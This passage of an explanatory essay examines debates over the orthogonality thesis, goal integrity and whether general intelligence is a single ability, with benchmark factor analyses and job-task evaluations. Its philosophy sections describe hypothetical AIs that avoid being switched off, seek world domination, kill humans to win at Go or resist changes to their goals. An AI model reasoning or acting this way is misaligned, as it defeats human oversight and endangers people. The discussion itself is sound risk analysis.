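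Omohundro described a chess computer that realizes more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would all improve its chess. It might also study its opponents' psychology, or conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to keep winning. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer becomes dangerous only once it considers more than which move to make.

They call this changing "frames", after the frame problem in AI, which in its most general form is the problem of specifying what is relevant in a situation. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it and let the child win, or may stop playing because something more important has come up.

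Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier receives an order and looks for good ways to carry it out. He may have to think hard about how to stay alive, but his problem hardly changes. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle develops, and she may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon think calling both "problem solvers" hides this difference.

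A system that could threaten humanity would have to consider more than its immediate task. The robot in Stuart Russell's example, which realises it "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", already does this. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can work out what is relevant to fetching coffee would not also realise that reflecting on its goals is relevant. If it did, it would have general intelligence, and they doubt that a system with general intelligence could have just any goal.

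The general is a poor example for this last step. She changes her battle plan after widening her frame from the battle to the war, but her final goal is still victory, and the story doesn't show her questioning it. The chess example has a similar problem, because the adult may have wanted a pleasant afternoon all along. Another of the paper's readers pointed out that a different parent might widen the frame, decide that the child needs to learn how hard the world is, and play to win.

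### What AlphaGo+++ could think

To show how arbitrary the stopping point looks, Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a hugely improved AlphaGo with instrumental superintelligence. They list four thoughts that the standard argument treats as accessible to it:

- It could win by bribing its opponent, so it will rob a bank to get the money.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
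- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

They then list ten thoughts that the argument treats as inaccessible. Four are about conduct: it is more honourable to win by playing well than by bribery, keeping a promise is better than breaking it, stabbing a human hurts them and should be avoided, and the system is responsible for its actions. Three are about consequences: world domination may involve suffering and rights violations, killing all humans has negative utility, and maximal overall utility is better than minimal. The other three are that some things matter more than winning at Go, that some goals are better than others, and that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.

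Only some of the ten thoughts, such as the claim that some things matter more than winning at Go, would give the system a reason to stop. The thought that world domination may cause suffering is a factual claim, which a superintelligence would be very unlikely to miss. Consistent goals are useful to almost any agent because inconsistent ones interfere with each other.

One reader tried to put people in AlphaGo+++'s position. Suppose you know that everyone you love is in a secret prison and that the people around you are simulated and not conscious. The prisoners will go free if White wins a certain game of Go and be tortured forever if Black wins. You would bribe the character playing Black, make sure nobody switched you off and gain as much influence as you could. You could still think about honour and promises, but they wouldn't change your mind.

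The example shows that an agent with a very wide frame can have all four of the "accessible" thoughts, but not that such an agent could want to win at Go for its own sake, since the person in the story cares about Go only as a way to save people. The reader answered that a designer could leave out the concern for people. The resulting machine might answer quiz questions about suffering correctly without caring about suffering.

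### Häggström's reply

Häggström argues that both premises of the standard argument need only instrumental intelligence. He says he would be "hard-pressed" to name any aspect of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal, so he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as a different kind of thing. Moral reasoning can serve a goal too. A con artist, for example, does better if he knows exactly what his victims would regard as a betrayal.

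Häggström goes through Müller and Cannon's four possibilities. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever humans can do intellectually. But he rejects the idea that it might revise its goals and not act on the new ones. In AI theory, an agent's goal is whatever it acts to achieve, so a "new goal" that made no difference to its actions wouldn't be its goal.

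He takes the other two possibilities more seriously. One is that a superintelligence could reflect but wouldn't. He expects it to think a great deal about its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is a large part of what intelligence is for. He is much less sure how often it would reflect on its final goal. Humans seem to do this more than other animals, so a more intelligent machine might do it even more. But he calls this extrapolating "wildly" and says the answer may depend on how people design the machine.

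The other possibility is that it would reflect on its final goal but not revise it. Häggström thinks this would nearly always happen because of goal integrity, an agent's tendency to protect its final goal from change. A paperclip maker that wondered whether preserving ecosystems was a better goal would judge "better" only by the number of paperclips, so it would usually keep its goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't realise that maximising paperclips is a narrow goal and that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then switch".

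He does allow exceptions of the kind that he, Miller and Yampolskiy had described. In one, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and tells it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor can find. If it agrees, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees to change its final goal because, judged by the old goal, the change is worth making: it leads to more paperclips.

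Häggström answers the question about AlphaGo+++ by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a system if the system can consider whether the thought is true, and strongly accessible if the system can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider all the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list, but it would not necessarily accept them, because greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

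Häggström says that for AlphaGo+++, which cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone wouldn't affect the number of wins, the claim that it has negative utility is false, and AlphaGo+++ is intelligent enough to reject the claim. If the claim means instead that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, AlphaGo+++ could accept it and still not care.

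This reply shows that the machine's mind need not contain a mysterious barrier. But it is persuasive partly because it defines words like "better" by the agent's own goal, and Müller and Cannon could say that this assumes what they dispute. Häggström accepts a version of this criticism. He admits that his answer to Lindenfors involves "a bit of circularity", because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips. The Moral Realism Tall Order, if true, would undermine that assumption.

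Häggström treats this possibility as lowering the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero, so he still accepts the conclusion that superintelligent AI poses a risk. He says he doesn't mean a tiny risk, and he estimates the existential risk from AI over the next 100 years at around 10%.

### Müller's answers to readers

A reader of Cannon's post objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that it could escape human control, not that it would. Müller, replying as VCM, confirmed that he and Cannon had meant "definitely" out of control. He added that the argument may not require this, in which case it has a different form.

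He also conceded that he and Cannon had left instrumental intelligence "somewhat under-defined". They had pictured it roughly as what a person would do with a given utility function, and he wasn't sure this describes any current or future machine. He thought people who use the idea to describe AI should give a more detailed account of it, based on the machines developers are actually building. He and Cannon had no theory of goals either, and he left open whether an agent needs some fixed goal to judge anything.

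In another comment, Müller restated the argument with a single factual premise, that there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is both out of human control and able to have any goals. This version is plainly valid, since the premise attributes both properties to the same system. Müller then objects that no system could have both, because the wide frame it would need to escape control would also let it reflect on its goals. This objection questions whether the premise is true, whereas the original complaint was that the argument is invalid. Analysing the word "intelligence" can't settle whether the premise is true.

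Müller's objection depends on a strong reading of the orthogonality thesis. He wrote that, as he and Cannon interpret it, an agent can't consider whether a world with more pleasure and less pain is better. A reader replied that the thesis makes no claim about what agents can consider, and that they can consider any proposition without being moved by it. Bostrom's wording supports the reader, because his thesis is about combinations of intelligence and final goals and doesn't mention which thoughts an agent can have. Müller and Cannon, not Bostrom, describe instrumental intelligence as belonging to an agent that doesn't reflect on its goal.

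Dung later made the same point in print. He agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goal, but says it might have no motive to change it. Humans seem to change their final goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and nobody stops wanting to breathe by reflecting on it. Hunger strikers are a difficult case, though they override their hunger rather than lose it. He also suggests that training gives an AI system its final goals by a process separate from its reasoning, which may not be true of people.

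### Does a rational agent have to keep its goal?

Häggström's case depends heavily on goal integrity, which Rhyss, Ward and Semler dispute. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will no longer want to paint the wall on the second. She knows this, and doesn't press it. She works towards her goal on the first day, and by the time she stops painting on the second she no longer has it, so she isn't failing to do something she wants to do. Rhyss, Ward and Semler conclude that she is never irrational about means and ends.

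A critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knowingly makes a choice that will prevent it. Rhyss answered that by the time the wall fails to turn blue, Marian no longer has any goal that this would frustrate.

Much of the disagreement is about how an agent evaluates its future. Suppose a paperclip maker can keep its goal and make 100 paperclips, or switch goals and make 1,000 thumbtacks. If it judges the future by its present goal, keeping the goal scores 100 and switching scores 0, so it keeps the goal. If it judges each stage of the future by the goal it will have then, keeping the goal scores 100 and switching scores 1,000, so it switches. An agent of the second kind would want to give itself very easy goals if it could, so a company is unlikely to build one on purpose.

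Rhyss denies that the argument assumes an agent of that kind. It is meant to show only that giving up a goal isn't irrational. Rhyss agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and finds it plausible that an AI might protect its goals for some other reason, such as caring about them the way Gandhi cared about not committing murder.

If Rhyss and colleagues are right, goal integrity doesn't follow from rationality alone, and Häggström needs an assumption about how people will build advanced AI. He could safely assume that it will judge its options by the goals it has at the time, since a system that didn't would be of little use for long projects. But Rhyss and colleagues' argument does little to support Müller and Cannon, because an agent that can drop its goal without being irrational has no particular reason to adopt a better one.

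### A reading that fits both premises

One meaning of "intelligence" might work in both premises, namely skill at achieving goals across many domains, with ethics as one of the subjects the system knows about. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. On this reading, a superintelligence could write excellent papers on moral philosophy and predict which of its actions people would find appalling. It would be skilled at ethics because it got the answers right, whether or not it acted on them.

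If "intelligence" means skill at achieving goals, it still includes the abilities that the premise about control requires. The system can act outside the game because understanding electricity, money and people helps it reach its goal. Whether it would also escape human control depends on its situation and can't be settled by a definition, but that is equally true if "intelligence" means general capability.

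The orthogonality thesis becomes the claim that a system could have all this knowledge and still have more or less any final goal. This is coherent, and the example of the con artist makes it easy to picture. So the argument doesn't have to use "intelligence" in two senses, and it isn't invalid for the reason Müller and Cannon give.

But the thesis is harder to defend on this reading. If instrumental intelligence belongs by definition to agents that don't question their goals, it is unsurprising that it can be combined with any goal. The claim that a mind with a deep understanding of ethics could want only paperclips needs evidence or further argument. Müller and Cannon are right that the example of a chess program that doesn't question the goal of winning is not enough to establish it.

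They consider two assumptions that a defender could add. The first is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. The second is that an AI could see what is right and lack the motivation to do it. They complain that people who warn about AI neither state nor defend relativism. Häggström calls their account of relativism a straw man, since he is highly sceptical of objective moral facts and still argues about ethics almost daily. The broad reading doesn't require relativism, because even if some goals are better than others, a machine could know which ones and be indifferent.

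The case for risk depends on the assumption that reflection won't reliably lead such a machine to goals that are safe for people. That assumption would hold if the machine kept its existing goals (goal integrity), but also if reflection replaced them with other harmful ones. Müller told readers that he and Cannon assume the results of reflection are "not random". One reader answered that AI systems might non-randomly come to see humans as evil for having enslaved them.

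Müller and Cannon's side has to assume more. The machine must reflect on its final goal, find a better one, be moved to adopt it, and end up with a goal that leaves room for people. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* tries to derive most of these steps from moral realism. It argues that a machine vastly more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would act accordingly, but it gives the orthogonality thesis about even odds of being true. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues instead that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But those needs may not include the welfare of anyone else.

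The reflection would also have to come early enough to prevent the harm. One reader of Müller and Cannon's paper imagined a machine that destroys all life and fills the galaxies with computers to prove every possible theorem about Go. Thirty million years later, it reflects and decides that Go doesn't matter.

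## Whether breadth is a single ability

Skill at achieving goals across many domains is the only reading of "intelligence" that fits both premises of the risk argument. This reading suggests that breadth is a single quantity that a system can have more or less of. Breadth might instead be many separate skills that usually occur together. "More intelligent" would then be a rough summary, like calling an athlete "fitter" for running faster and lifting more. The difference matters for safety because a developer might be able to leave out a dangerous skill if it is separate from the others, but not if a single ability produces them all.

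### Are humans general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, denies that even people are generally intelligent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that humans seem general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving around and recognising objects. People then define generality by those abilities and so judge themselves to be general.

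Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, as their main example. He has adapted to chess about as well as a human can, yet he would lose to programs that aren't especially hard to write. The researchers conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans as a species are bad at it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other if every possible problem counts equally. Suppose a machine has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and must predict the next one. If all continuations are equally likely, a machine that continues the pattern with 0 will be right half the time, and so will one that breaks it with 1. They add that a system with limited energy and an endless number of tasks would have almost none for each, so they expect specialised systems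 to outperform general ones.

The theorem is sound, but in the real world some problems occur more often than others. Patterns tend to continue, and a method that relies on this can succeed at many different real tasks. The point about energy depends on each task requiring its own separate effort, which is often not the case. A child spends years learning to read, but doesn't have to learn again for law, chemistry and cookery. Whether a generalist can compete depends on how much one skill helps with another, which the theorem doesn't cover.

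LeCun had already made this case in public, and in 2025 Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the reply defines universal intelligence as acting well in every computable environment, which nobody claims humans can do, and general intelligence as being able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis thinks brains can do the latter and are therefore "extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough time, memory or attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

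Both standards are too extreme to be much use. No finite system could meet the universal one. The other is too easy to meet with unlimited time and memory, since even a 1980s home computer could then compute anything computable.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a more modest standard in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another online supplement to their book. They treat generality as a matter of degree. A falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can go miles below the surface, but humans have gone faster and deeper in machines they designed. Humans can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, so their intelligence isn't universal, but it is much more general than Deep Blue's. AlphaGo's falls in between, because a variant of its algorithm broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games but couldn't have fetched milk from a shop.

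Yudkowsky and Soares judge a system's generality by how much it can learn, not by how much it knows. They imagine two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to her office and the shops, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic and perhaps help design the streets of another town. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature theory of what makes some kinds of learning more like Beth's.

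Yudkowsky thinks people underrate general intelligence because they compare humans with one another. Humans are better than chimpanzees at building ships, forging metal and fighting with spears, although evolution had no time to give humans an instinct for each. He infers that such different tasks share a lot of hidden mental work, such as planning in stages and correcting movements as they happen.

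Culture could explain part of this difference. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that writing, mathematics and scientific institutions appeared after the human brain had largely stopped evolving. A person raised alone in a forest wouldn't build a ship either. But chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to build ships, so humans must also have an unusual capacity for learning what others know.

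The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of artificial general intelligence. They would judge it by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how many it can learn, which is nearly what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by generality.

Current models do worse by this standard than their exam results suggest. For *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had models play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. As of July, it had found little evidence that they learned from experience. Four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. Models can therefore now work out unfamiliar rules, but getting better with each attempt may be a different skill.

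### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel keep goals and breadth in their definition of intelligence but deny that all minds belong on one scale. They call AI "strange" because its strengths and weaknesses don't come in the combinations people are used to.

Someone who does well on an IQ test may well be good at other things too, because the people psychologists have studied tend to show that pattern. A language model has a different design and history, so an above-average score shows that it is good at IQ tests but doesn't justify the same guess about its other abilities.

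Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally cautious about what failures show. An image classifier may label a huge range of pictures correctly and then make a mistake no human would, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to features in images that people can't see, though critics often take such mistakes as proof that the system has understood nothing. Nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions.

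People who expect AI to reach human level before surpassing it may therefore be surprised. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who thinks chatbots already combine superhuman skills with deficits that few adults have. Such a system might never go through a stage where it resembles a person.

Part of their case against a single scale is that one number loses a huge amount of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. They expect weak correlations, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of separate human intelligences and the many animals that are brilliant at a few tasks and poor at the rest. Researchers can check how strongly abilities are correlated in AI models.

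### From test scores to a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even if the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single factor, which he called g for "general intelligence", explained this. Researchers often look for such a factor with principal component analysis, which replaces many scores with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation between test-takers as possible.

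Suppose a large group of people take tests in arithmetic, vocabulary and spatial puzzles. Each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The scores are rescaled so that each test has a variance of 1, for a total of 3. The weighted sum that captures the most variation, called the first component, counts the three tests equally because they are equally related. Its variance is 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4, so it captures 2.4/3, or 80%, of the variation. The other two components capture 10% each. If the tests were unrelated, each component would capture a third.

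Now suppose that arithmetic and vocabulary have a correlation of 0.8, but spatial puzzles have a correlation of only 0.2 with either. The first component's share drops to 63%, and a second component, which mostly reflects the spatial puzzles, captures 30%. A single overall score would be a poor guide to how someone does on the spatial puzzles.

According to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a battery of tests, and g is a strong predictor of success in education and at work. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical pattern, "psychometric g", from "psychological g", a single mental capacity proposed as its cause. Researchers still disagree about what causes this well-established pattern.

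A general factor can appear in test scores without a general ability, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. If a mind has 1,000 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 500 of them, any two tests will share about 250 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. With three such tests, the first component will capture about two thirds of the variation, even though the skills are unrelated.

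### Language models as test-takers

The same method works for AI if each model is treated as a person and each benchmark, or standard test for AI, as an exam. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks from a set in which every pair had at least five models in common. It used rank correlations, which depend only on the order in which two benchmarks place the models. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test does.

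Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variation in scores. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, from 0.19 for the hardest mathematics problems to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions, so models that ranked higher on this component tended to do better on every benchmark. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the most similar models, which may have made the models look more consistent than they are.

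The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave high weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The researcher couldn't interpret it until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on it were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

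Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among these 19 models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Krakauer also reports an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac with a much larger sample.

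| Test-takers | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|
| Humans, typical test batteries | 40–60% |
| AI models, Epoch AI | About 50% |
| 591 AI models, Ilić and Gignac | About 66% |
| 19 AI models, Krakauer | 90% |
| The same 19 models, adjusted for release date | 77% |

These shares aren't directly comparable, because a short battery gives a higher share than a long one. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component captures 60% of the variation with five tests but only about 52% with thirty. Krakauer's 90% comes from five tests, so it doesn't show that AI models are more uniformly able than people. The correlations are still much too high for AI abilities to vary independently.

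### Newer models are better at everything

Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet have larger vocabularies because they tend to be older. Release dates can have the same effect on AI benchmarks. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any benchmark, so a study that includes both will find high correlations between benchmarks even if the underlying skills are unrelated. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations depend on the release dates of the models compared. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024, among which scores on different tests are less likely to correlate.

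Krakauer corrected for release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. This trend explained 47% to 72% of the variation, depending on the benchmark. He then repeated the analysis using each model's distance above or below the trend. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated. A model that scored above the trend in mathematics also tended to score above it in other subjects.

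Model size is another likely cause. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied results from a public leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Human test-takers have no equivalent, so methods from psychology don't allow for it. When Kearns built size into the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities better predicted scores on new benchmarks.

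If Kearns is right, the general factor is partly a measure of how much developers spent. The factor is still real, and anyone who trains a larger model in the usual way should still expect many skills to improve at once, including some that nobody aimed to improve. But this pattern describes models made in the usual way, and it may not hold for models made differently.

Krakauer thinks the general factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among later ones. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as companies began to train models to reason at length and to use tools. The three groups contained only eight, seven and four models, and Krakauer concedes that the last is too small for a statistical test. Some of the benchmarks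 were also getting too easy. When every good model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are partly luck, which doesn't carry over from one test to another.

He also subtracts the general factor and finds that the leftover scores are mostly negatively correlated, which he takes as a sign that gaining one ability weakens another. Most of this negative correlation follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, so a model's five leftover scores have to add up to about zero. The average correlation therefore has to be close to −1/4 for any set of models, and Krakauer's is −0.24. The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, so there may be two smaller groups of skills beneath the general factor.

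### A factor among models and a mechanism inside one

Rich countries tend to have better roads, hospitals and schools than poor ones because they can afford all three. A principal component analysis of countries would therefore show a strong general factor, even though the three have no internal mechanism in common.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be developed separately, but developers invest in all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

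The history of AI includes examples of each. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict ordinary web text were outperforming specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use and its models didn't also become outstanding at mathematics. It gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, which they would have less reason to buy if every skill improved together. Even this is inconclusive, because training on one specialised task might help with many others.

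The most direct test would be to find a skill that no developer had trained for and see whether it rises with the general factor. Epoch AI would like to do this but doesn't know what the models were trained on, so it can't tell which skills qualify.

Studies of differences between models may also fail to explain their breadth. Yudkowsky's analogy is someone trying to build the first aeroplane by measuring the speed and turning circle of many pigeons. They could extract a "Fly-Q" that predicts which pigeons fly better, but it wouldn't explain how pigeons stay in the air. Similarly, the differences that make one language model better than another may have little to do with why any of them can learn so many things. Their breadth could depend on a trait that all the models share, and a principal component can't capture a trait that doesn't vary.

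### One scale or four

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that one dimension is enough. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a model two units above that difficulty 88%, and a model one unit below it 27%. The formula lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

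The index is better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the size of each gap depends on the shape of the curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention, and other curves can fit the scores equally well. Models' scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97, so replacing the scores with ranks changes little overall. The essay also warns that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so a change in the tests can look like a change in AI progress.

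An overall score can also hide differences that matter to users. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. These gaps are real but small, as we would expect from a strong general factor and a weaker second one.

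A single scale fits the results much less well when it includes humans as well as models. Most people get nearly everything right on certain visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single scale gives each test one difficulty rating, so it can't make the puzzles easier for people and the science questions easier for those models.

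In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the index to four dimensions for this reason. In their version, each benchmark draws on four skills in different proportions. They labelled these fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks such as software projects), and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests). This version predicted scores the researchers had held back much better than a one-dimensional version did. The best models were above every group of humans in scientific knowledge, around the level of a skilled non-specialist on long tasks, and still below human experts in fluid intelligence.

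The four dimensions are less certain than their names suggest. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the calculations produced a single answer only with added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at every skill. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently. The results also became outdated quickly. They projected that models would reach the level of human experts in fluid intelligence in spring 2027, but GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests that define this skill, by November 2026.

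Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore right about comparisons between people and machines, where using one scale leads to contradictory conclusions, but less so about comparisons among language models, where one number summarizes much of the difference between models.

### From scores to finished work

Epoch AI has tested whether models that top its index can do its employees' jobs. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results by the standards they expect of human work (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average scores, both 65%.

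The next round, in November, tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work, 17 points behind Fable. On research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans.

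Any general measure works less well when the test-takers are very similar, so a 17-point gap between tied models is weak evidence against the index. Height helps explain who becomes a professional basketball player, but it is much less useful for predicting which professional is best, because nearly all of them are tall. The index would easily separate Fable 5.2 from a 2023 model, but it can't separate two models at the top, where differences in particular skills matter more than the small difference in the general score.

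A different employer might also have ranked them the other way round. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite being bad at software engineering. Because of the same weighting problem, which model is "better at real work" depends on whose work is counted and how much weight it gets.

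Hong and colleagues give several reasons why a model's benchmark scores may not match its ability to do useful work. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Real jobs also require a worker to find out the context, deal with complications and complete many steps. Suppose two models score 98% and 95% on a benchmark of single steps, a difference of three points. On a task with 20 such steps, where one mistake ruins the result, the first model will succeed 67% of the time and the second only 36%.

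### One try and every try

An average score also hides where a model fails. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define generality as performance across a range of tasks, without assuming that a hidden trait called intelligence produces it, but they think the average isn't enough. Two models might each solve 80% of a set of problems, one failing only the hardest fifth and the other failing scattered problems, including trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues would call the first more general because its success declines cleanly as problems get harder, so people can predict what it can do.

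A score from a single try also doesn't show how consistent a model is. Suppose a model gets 97% of a set of easy questions right. If it always fails the same 3% and always gets the rest right, people can learn which questions not to give it. If its mistakes fall at random, it will get any given question right five times in a row only about 86% of the time (0.97 to the fifth power), and people will have to check all its answers.

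*HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 short visual questions in seven categories, from reading text in images to tracking objects, and found them consistently weak on tasks that people find easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that AI systems struggle to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably. Epoch AI's second component set vision apart from office work. Vision may therefore be one of the abilities least tied to the rest, at least in systems built mainly around text.

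*HumanSightBench* covers only one kind of task, so it is a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. Still, its results make it hard to describe AI models as simply above or below human level, since the best models outperform most experts on some scientific exams.

A model that makes such errors is a poor choice to run a power station, but it could still do harm when it can try many times and needs to succeed only once, such as in searching for a flaw in a computer system. People who judge AI by its most basic mistakes will underestimate what it can do on a good try, though its best results would lead them to overestimate how well it does routine work.

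### Do dangerous abilities come with useful ones?

Someone might try to make AI safe by building a system that knows how to do good things but not bad ones. Yudkowsky compares this to asking for a car-driving AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. The two tasks require nearly the same mental work, so a system that can do one can almost do the other. The developer would have to add a safeguard to stop the system from driving red cars, and if the safeguard failed, the system would drive them perfectly well.

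Yudkowsky gives an equally silly example from the opposite extreme, the worry that a program for playing noughts and crosses must have a mind general enough to take over the world. People once wrongly thought that superhuman Go would require general intelligence. The serious disagreements are about pairs of abilities in between, such as whether an AI could be a superb engineer and know very little about human psychology, or make excellent predictions without being close to making and carrying out plans of its own. Yudkowsky observes that people who believe in a central general ability tend to answer no.

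Some pairs of abilities are very close. Finding a software flaw to repair it is much the same work as finding one to exploit it. Other pairs look further apart. Benchmark results suggest that both kinds exist, since scores in mathematics, coding and scientific knowledge have tended to rise together, while vision has lagged behind.

In Epoch AI's deep world, a company that wanted only a better scientist would also get a better hacker and a better manipulator. In the contingent world, it would get only what it trained for. Dangerous abilities would still arrive in the contingent world, because someone had paid to train for them or for something very similar. Epoch AI sees no barrier in principle to training for everything, and companies will keep doing so as long as the money lasts.

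Correlations among existing models can't show how separable two abilities are, because most leading models come from companies that wanted as many abilities as they could get. A better test would be to train a model without any material on a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, and then measure whether it has the skill anyway. Even if the model clearly lacked the skill, that might not last. If generality is the ability to learn, a sufficiently general system could pick up the skill later from whatever it could read, as Yudkowsky's imaginary Go player learned about telephones.

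## Experiments and incidents in which ability and intended goals come apart

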